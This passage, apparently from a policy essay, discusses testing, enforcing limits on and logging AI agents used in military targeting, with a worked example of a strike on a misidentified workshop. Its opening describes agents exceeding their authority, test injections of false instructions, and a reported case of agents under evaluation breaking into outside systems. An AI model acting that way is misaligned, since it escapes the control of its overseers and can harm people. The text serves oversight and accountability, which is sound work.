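Testing matters most where an agent could exceed its authority. An agent allowed to read target records might also be able to edit them. One that can request drone video might pull a drone away from a convoy that needs protection. An agent might also start a second agent with permissions nobody intended. In each case, testers can set a task that the agent would finish sooner by exceeding its authority, and see whether it stops to ask. They should also try cutting the agent's communications, letting a permission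 expire halfway through a task, and planting a false instruction in a captured document.

The test itself needs firm boundaries. Richard and colleagues mention that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes, in which agents under test had broken into outside organisations' systems.

A limit is safer if software outside the agent enforces it. An agent instructed not to nominate a building without a recent image may do so anyway, but a database can be set to reject the nomination. Richard and colleagues list enforceable limits, a bounded mission and a known amount of variation between runs among the narrower claims that testers could support once the methods mature. To measure the variation, testers might give an agent the same building 50 times. If it opens the newest image in 44 runs, an officer who sees only one run has roughly a 12% chance of getting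 an answer from a run in which the agent didn't open that image.

An agent that keeps a memory can also change between testing and a strike without anyone updating it. Richard and colleagues therefore want some evidence to come from monitoring the agent in service, and want each remaining uncertainty to have an owner and an expiry condition. When the evidence expires, somebody has to decide again whether to keep using the agent.

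### What a log must hold

Tests show what an agent tends to do, but an inquiry needs to know what it did on one particular morning. The Pentagon already requires something similar of programmers who use AI. An instruction in effect since 8 September makes them keep a record of models, versions and significant datasets, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. That instruction covers software development. To reconstruct a decision to attack, a log would have to hold:

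- the data behind the target, with the date when a sensor or a person last observed it;
- the exact version of the model, its instructions and, for an agent, the sources it searched and the ones it could have searched but didn't;
- the options the officer saw, and those the software dropped, with the reason;
- the threshold, who set it and when;
- how long each person had the file and its images open, and how many other files were waiting;
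- any dissent, who expressed it and what reply they got.

The headquarters should also keep a working copy of the model. If a supplier withdraws a version, or the Pentagon orders its removal as it did with Claude, investigators may no longer be able to rerun it on the same data. The log has to store the original answer because a language model can give a different one when rerun.

### One strike in the log

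Suppose a headquarters attacks a building where it believes the enemy repairs drones. The building turns out to be a furniture workshop, and four people die. The log contains these entries:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The colonel in charge of targeting lowers the threshold for nominations from 0.90 to 0.80 |
| 14 March, 09:03 | The agent searches the target database and intercepted calls, but not the public map |
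| 09:06 | It scores the workshop at 0.83; the newest image is 11 months old |
| 09:07 | The software drafts five options and shows three. A penalty for delay removes "wait for the drone at 16:00" |
| 10:10 | A major opens the file, with 14 others waiting |
| 10:15 | An analyst notes that one of the two intercepted calls may concern another street |
| 10:21 | The major approves the target. She has had the image open for 40 seconds and has not answered the note |
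| 10:40 | The brigade commander orders the attack |
| 11:25 | The crew launches a missile |

If the log links each login to the order that delegated the decision, it can show whether that person had the authority to make it. Suppose an order allowed the major to approve workshops, but no order allowed the colonel to change the threshold. A building that scored 0.83 would never have reached the major under the old threshold.

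Her **knowledge** is harder to verify. The age of the image was on her screen, and the analyst's note arrived six minutes before she approved the target, but the log can't show whether she took in either one. It does show that the software had dropped the option of waiting and that the agent had not looked at the map, neither of which she could have learned from the file.

She had the file open for 11 minutes. If a proper check takes 30, she spent too little time on it. The 14 waiting files suggest that she didn't have 30 minutes to spend, unless the logs show that she worked just as fast on quieter days.

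The log of one strike contains almost nothing about the officer's power to refuse, except that the screen had a "reject" button. Investigators would need to know how many targets other officers had rejected and what happened to those officers. They would also have to interview the staff, because a colonel's threats are unlikely to appear in the log.

**Traceability** mostly holds, because each action has a name beside it. But nobody recorded who chose the penalty for delay, even though it removed the safest option from the major's screen.

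On this evidence, the major is responsible for approving the target without addressing the analyst's doubt, and the colonel is responsible for the threshold. Someone still has to explain the penalty. Without the log, the major would probably have taken the blame for all of it.

### Whom the record protects

A critic could object that logs protect institutions more than they inform anyone's judgement. An officer who expects lawyers to read her reasons will write them for lawyers. Her headquarters can present a complete file as proof of a careful decision, even if nobody thought about the target. The headquarters also controls who sees the file, and the Pentagon's silence about its Minab inquiry shows how long that control can last. Because the log records the exact second she clicked, it may also make it easier to turn the officer into a crumple zone, the person who takes the blame when the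 system fails.

Documentation rules can also influence decisions. A Pentagon release, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, requires officials who approve the use of counter-drone systems to treat delay as an operational risk. They must document any denial, with a rationale, and send it to a task force. The release mentions no matching duty to explain an approval. It concerns permission to use equipment, and cutting months of paperwork is a reasonable aim. But if a targeting cell had the same rule, a tired officer with doubts could avoid the paperwork by approving the strike.

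The objection is correct about records that people read only after a disaster, such as the analyst's 2019 remark about the school at Minab. A log can improve a decision only if part of it reaches the officer before she decides. In the workshop case, the software could have blocked the approval until the major answered the analyst's note, and it could have listed the dropped options under the three it recommended.

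Approvals and refusals should also require equally long explanations. If reviewers spend one minute explaining each of 240 decisions, they lose four hours per shift, enough time for eight proper checks. That is still a fairly small amount of time, because a computer can record nearly everything else in the log automatically.

None of this would stop a headquarters from hiding an embarrassing log. To prevent this, the system should automatically send a copy to an inspector outside the chain of command, who would have to report by a fixed date on any strike that killed civilians. The people whose decisions the log records should not hold the only copy, even if there may be good reason to keep parts of it from the public for years.
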